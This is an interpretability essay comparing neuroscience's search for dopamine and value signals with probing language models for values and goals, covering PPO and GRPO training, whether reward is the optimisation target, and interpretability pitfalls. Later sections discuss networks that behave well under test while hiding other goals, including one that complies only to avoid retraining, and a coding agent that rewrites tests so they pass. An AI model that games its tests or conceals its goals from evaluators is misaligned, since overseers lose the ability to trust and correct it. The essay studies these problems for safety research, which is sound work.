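Neuroscientists had good clues about where to look for value signals before anyone applied a formula. Experiments had identified brain areas that rats would work to stimulate, drug studies had implicated dopamine, and anatomists had traced the fibres. Dopamine neurons also sit in a few clusters and share a chemical messenger, so Steinberg and colleagues could insert a gene into them without first deciding what the neurons signal.

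A network's activations have no chemical labels. Xu and colleagues called some neurons in language models "dopamine neurons" only because a probe relied on them to predict errors. If that interpretation turned out to be wrong, nothing would set those neurons apart, whereas a monkey's dopamine neurons would still release dopamine even if researchers had misinterpreted their activity.

Neuroscientists in different laboratories can agree on where the striatum is, but it isn't clear what the parts of a network are. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders provide features as alternative units, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can divide the same activations into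 features in more than one way. Two autoencoders trained separately can produce different sets of features, although the two sets may cover much the same range of activity.

Researchers have fewer clues about where to look in a network than in a brain, so they need a clearer idea of what to look for, which strengthens the case for theory. Networks do offer some clues, such as the weights that change when training rewards a new behaviour and the connections between candidate signals. For example, when Xu and colleagues zeroed value neurons in early layers, the dopamine neurons in later layers stopped predicting errors, while zeroing random neurons had little effect. This suggests that the two groups work together, although general damage to the model's reasoning could have had the same result.

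### Errors that stay in the training code

A monkey's brain has to compute its own prediction errors, because nothing else can adjust its connections. When developers train a network by reinforcement learning, a separate program computes the errors and adjusts the weights.

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, set out how this works in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. The actor is the network that will eventually be used, and the critic estimates the value function. After each step, the training program computes the temporal-difference error from the critic's estimates. It uses these errors to estimate the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable.

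Suppose the critic estimates the chance of solving a problem at 0.4, and the actor's last step gives the right answer, for a reward of 1. The error is $1-0.4=0.6$. The training program changes the actor's weights in proportion to 0.6, but the actor never receives that number as an input. *Le Critique* (2026) reports that, for language models, the critic was typically a copy of the model with an extra output for a single number. Once training ends, developers can delete the critic and keep the actor. Someone who then searches the actor for a prediction error is looking for something that the training program computed from the critic's values.

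De Oliveira and colleagues note that the actor and critic sometimes share weights to save memory. When they do, training the critic also changes the weights that the actor uses, so the finished network is more likely to contain information about value.

Other methods train no critic at all. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), partly because a critic about as large as the language model itself takes a lot of memory and computation. The training program samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in that work, and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

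$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one answer in a group of four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. In the basic version, the program applies an answer's advantage equally to all its tokens, whether they were part of the crucial step or a detour. This procedure has no equivalent of the dopamine burst, which occurs at the moment prospects improve. The advantage also depends on the other answers in the group, which are not part of the network's input while it generates an answer.

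Critics seem more useful when a task is long. De Oliveira and colleagues compared the two methods on five standard control tasks, and PPO with its critic did substantially better on all of them except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. Value estimates may therefore be important for training an agent to carry out long tasks, and still end up in a critic that developers discard after training.

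Could the actor contain values anyway? Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some information about them. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\tau},$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of that action, $V(s)$ is the value of the state, and $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. With $\tau=1$ and two actions worth 3 and 2, the agent picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. But it would do the same if they were worth 103 and 102. Even this ideal policy only needs the difference between the values, so we can't infer from the formula that the network represents how good its situation is.

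The evidence suggests that language models often carry information about how much reward to expect. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a simple regression on a model's internal activity to predict its average reward on a question. Across four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, the regression was about as accurate as a separately trained critic of the same size as the model, and often more accurate. However, the regression had access to the model's attempt at the question and its uncertainty about each token, which the critic here did not. The regression also predicts only how likely the model is to succeed, and a network could carry that information just by representing how hard the question is.

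A network needs its own prediction errors more when it has to learn while it runs. Llama had to do this in its game for points, and Demircan and colleagues found features in it that resembled prediction errors, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next token. A smaller version of Llama, with 8 billion parameters, played at about chance level, so this kind of learning doesn't appear in every language model.

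Reward also plays a different role. Schultz's monkeys tasted the juice they were given, but *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* argues that networks receive nothing like this. It compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none of them was ever given a biscuit. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner similarly argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as routines for recognising and picking up rubbish, and that we shouldn't expect the trained network to seek reward for its own sake.

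*When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that this can fail because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that runs its own learning algorithm. That algorithm might pursue reward even if the training method that produced it did not. Neuroscientists could safely assume that thirsty monkeys want juice, but neither argument lets us infer a network's goal from its training reward.

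### Choices that do not reveal the goal

Neuroeconomists checked value signals against monkeys' choices, and they had no reason to think the monkeys were hiding their preferences. Alignment researchers worry most about networks that behave as their developers wish during tests but would pursue something else if they had the chance. The choices such a network makes during tests are a poor guide to its goal.

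Two networks can make exactly the same choices between pairs of tasks for different reasons. One might pick helpful tasks because it prefers them, and the other because it expects its developers to retrain it if it doesn't. Utilities fitted only to the choices would be the same for both networks. If researchers then train a probe on each network to predict those utilities, the training doesn't favour a probe that detects the second network's reason, because detecting it wouldn't make the predictions more accurate. Testing the probe on new tasks doesn't help either, as long as the network has the same reason to behave well on them.

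The two networks must differ somewhere inside, and a probe might use an activation that changes when the hidden goal becomes relevant. When instructions gave Gemma a different character, Gemma's probe did follow preferences that it hadn't been trained on. But the researchers could check the probe against Gemma's choices, which also changed. With a hidden goal, they would have no such choices to compare with the probe's scores.

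Gilg and colleagues warn of a related problem with probes meant to detect dangerous behaviour such as deception. Researchers often train these probes while a model plays one character and use them when it may be playing another. The same direction can encode something different when the character changes.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend "model organisms", networks built for testing hypotheses about how networks work. Researchers could train a network to have a particular hidden goal, then check whether another team's method finds it. They couldn't run this test on monkeys, because nobody can give a monkey a known utility function. But a goal planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

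### A value is not a goal

Even if a probe perfectly recovered the value a network assigns to each option, we would not know what gives the option that value or what the network would seek in other circumstances.

Take a programming agent that judges proposed changes to some software by

$$V=a\times(\text{bugs fixed})+b\times(\text{tests newly passed}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ add up to 1. An agent with $a=1$ aims to fix the software, and an agent with $b=1$ aims to make the tests pass.

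| Proposed change | Bugs fixed | Tests newly passed | Value if $a=1$ | Value if $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough repair | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Partial repair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting the tests so that they pass | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If researchers offer only the first three changes, both agents make the same choices, even between gambles. These changes make one more test pass for each bug they fix, so a change that fixes $n$ bugs is worth $(a+b)n=n$ for any split between $a$ and $b$. Recording more choices of this kind, or measuring the values more precisely, cannot reveal the split. The fourth change is worth $5b$, which can be anything from 0 to 5. The agent that wants to fix the software values it no more than doing nothing, while the other agent prefers it to everything else on the list.

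To tell the agents apart, researchers have to give them a case where fixing bugs and passing tests conflict. Leathers and Olson similarly used penalties to separate value from salience, but only because they had already thought of salience. A researcher who never imagines that an agent might rewrite its tests won't include the fourth row.

Access to the network may help here. Gilg and colleagues distinguish evaluative representations, such as representing ice cream as good, from descriptive ones, such as representing it as cold. If the agent has one descriptive feature for fixed bugs and another for passed tests, a researcher can alter each in turn and see which one changes the value signal. But if fixed bugs and passed tests always occurred together in training, the network may have a single feature for both. Then nothing inside it would correspond to wanting one rather than the other, and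 its behavior in the fourth case could depend on details that have little to do with a goal.

Studies of brains leave the same gap. Stauffer and colleagues measured how much each monkey valued different amounts of juice, but their utility curves don't show whether the monkeys wanted the water or the sugar. This mattered less to neuroeconomists, who mainly wanted to explain how animals compare options. But someone who wants to predict how an AI system will choose among new options needs to know what makes an option good to the system.

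### One body or many characters

A language model can play a helpful assistant in one conversation and a villain with opposite preferences in the next, using the same weights. A monkey's preferences also change, for example once it has drunk enough juice, but they still belong to the same animal, with one body and one history. Before looking for where a goal is stored in a language model, we therefore have to establish whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing.

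A single underlying agent may be playing all the characters. Some researchers call this agent the "Shoggoth", after a monster in horror fiction. If it exists, a neuroscientist's approach would suit the network well, because there would be one set of preferences to find. Gilg and colleagues reasoned that probes trained on several characters might then pick up preferences common to all of them, but they found no clear sign of any. This is some evidence against a single agent, but only for preferences that show up in choices between tasks. An agent playing characters might not let its own preferences affect those choices.

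If a network contains no single agent, researchers may still be able to find the preferences of one character. The assistant's preferences can matter a great deal in practice, because it is the character people mostly deal with. But researchers would not learn from them what the network does when a user or an unusual document brings out another character. The characters share some of the machinery for preferences, so researchers probably don't have to start again for each one.

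### Goals as descriptions

Some people doubt that there is a goal to find inside a network. They see a goal as a summary that an observer uses to predict behaviour, which needs no counterpart inside the system, just as Friedman's billiards player did not need to know geometry. We can say that a bacterium aims to multiply because it divides whenever conditions allow, but no part of it represents that aim. A network trained by trial and error could likewise be a large collection of habits that looks purposeful from outside. Turner's routines for recognising and picking up rubbish would fit this view. We would also expect steering to fail in Craftax, as it did, if the agent had no goal signal.

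Systems that have behaved alike so far can still act differently later, depending on what is inside them. For example, an agent with stored values and one with only a policy may both seem to want juice, but if juice is no longer available, only the first still has a preference among the remaining options. A system that plans is more likely to contain something that corresponds to its apparent goal, because it must have some criterion for ranking the predicted outcomes of the plans it compares. A researcher could in principle find and change that criterion.

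Both positions could be right about different networks. The steering results are evidence that Gemma has an internal signal that affects which task it picks, so the signal seems to be more than an observer's description. It may still fall well short of a goal, because it could score each task as it comes up without representing any outcome that Gemma acts to bring about.

### What the two searches share

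Hu and colleagues show that, despite these differences, people who study brains and people who study networks face the same basic problems in interpreting a signal. For example, a brain or network can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers can tell which category of object a person is looking at from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person categorises the object. Language networks also encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

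Measurements also depend on the researcher's choices. Activation patching can give different results depending on how researchers alter the input and which score they use to judge the effect, much as the 70 imaging teams' answers varied with their analyses.

An intervention can change behaviour without revealing what the altered part normally does. If experimenters suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's signals. Something similar could explain why zeroing 1 per cent of the neurons in a single layer left a model almost unable to solve mathematics problems. Later layers may have failed because they lost their usual input, even if the zeroed neurons neither did the reasoning nor estimated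 value.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part does nothing because removing it has little effect. When researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, and its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced the area in both halves, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown. Deleting Gemma's preference direction changed very few of its choices, so the obvious next experiment is to delete that direction together with the others that predict its preferences.
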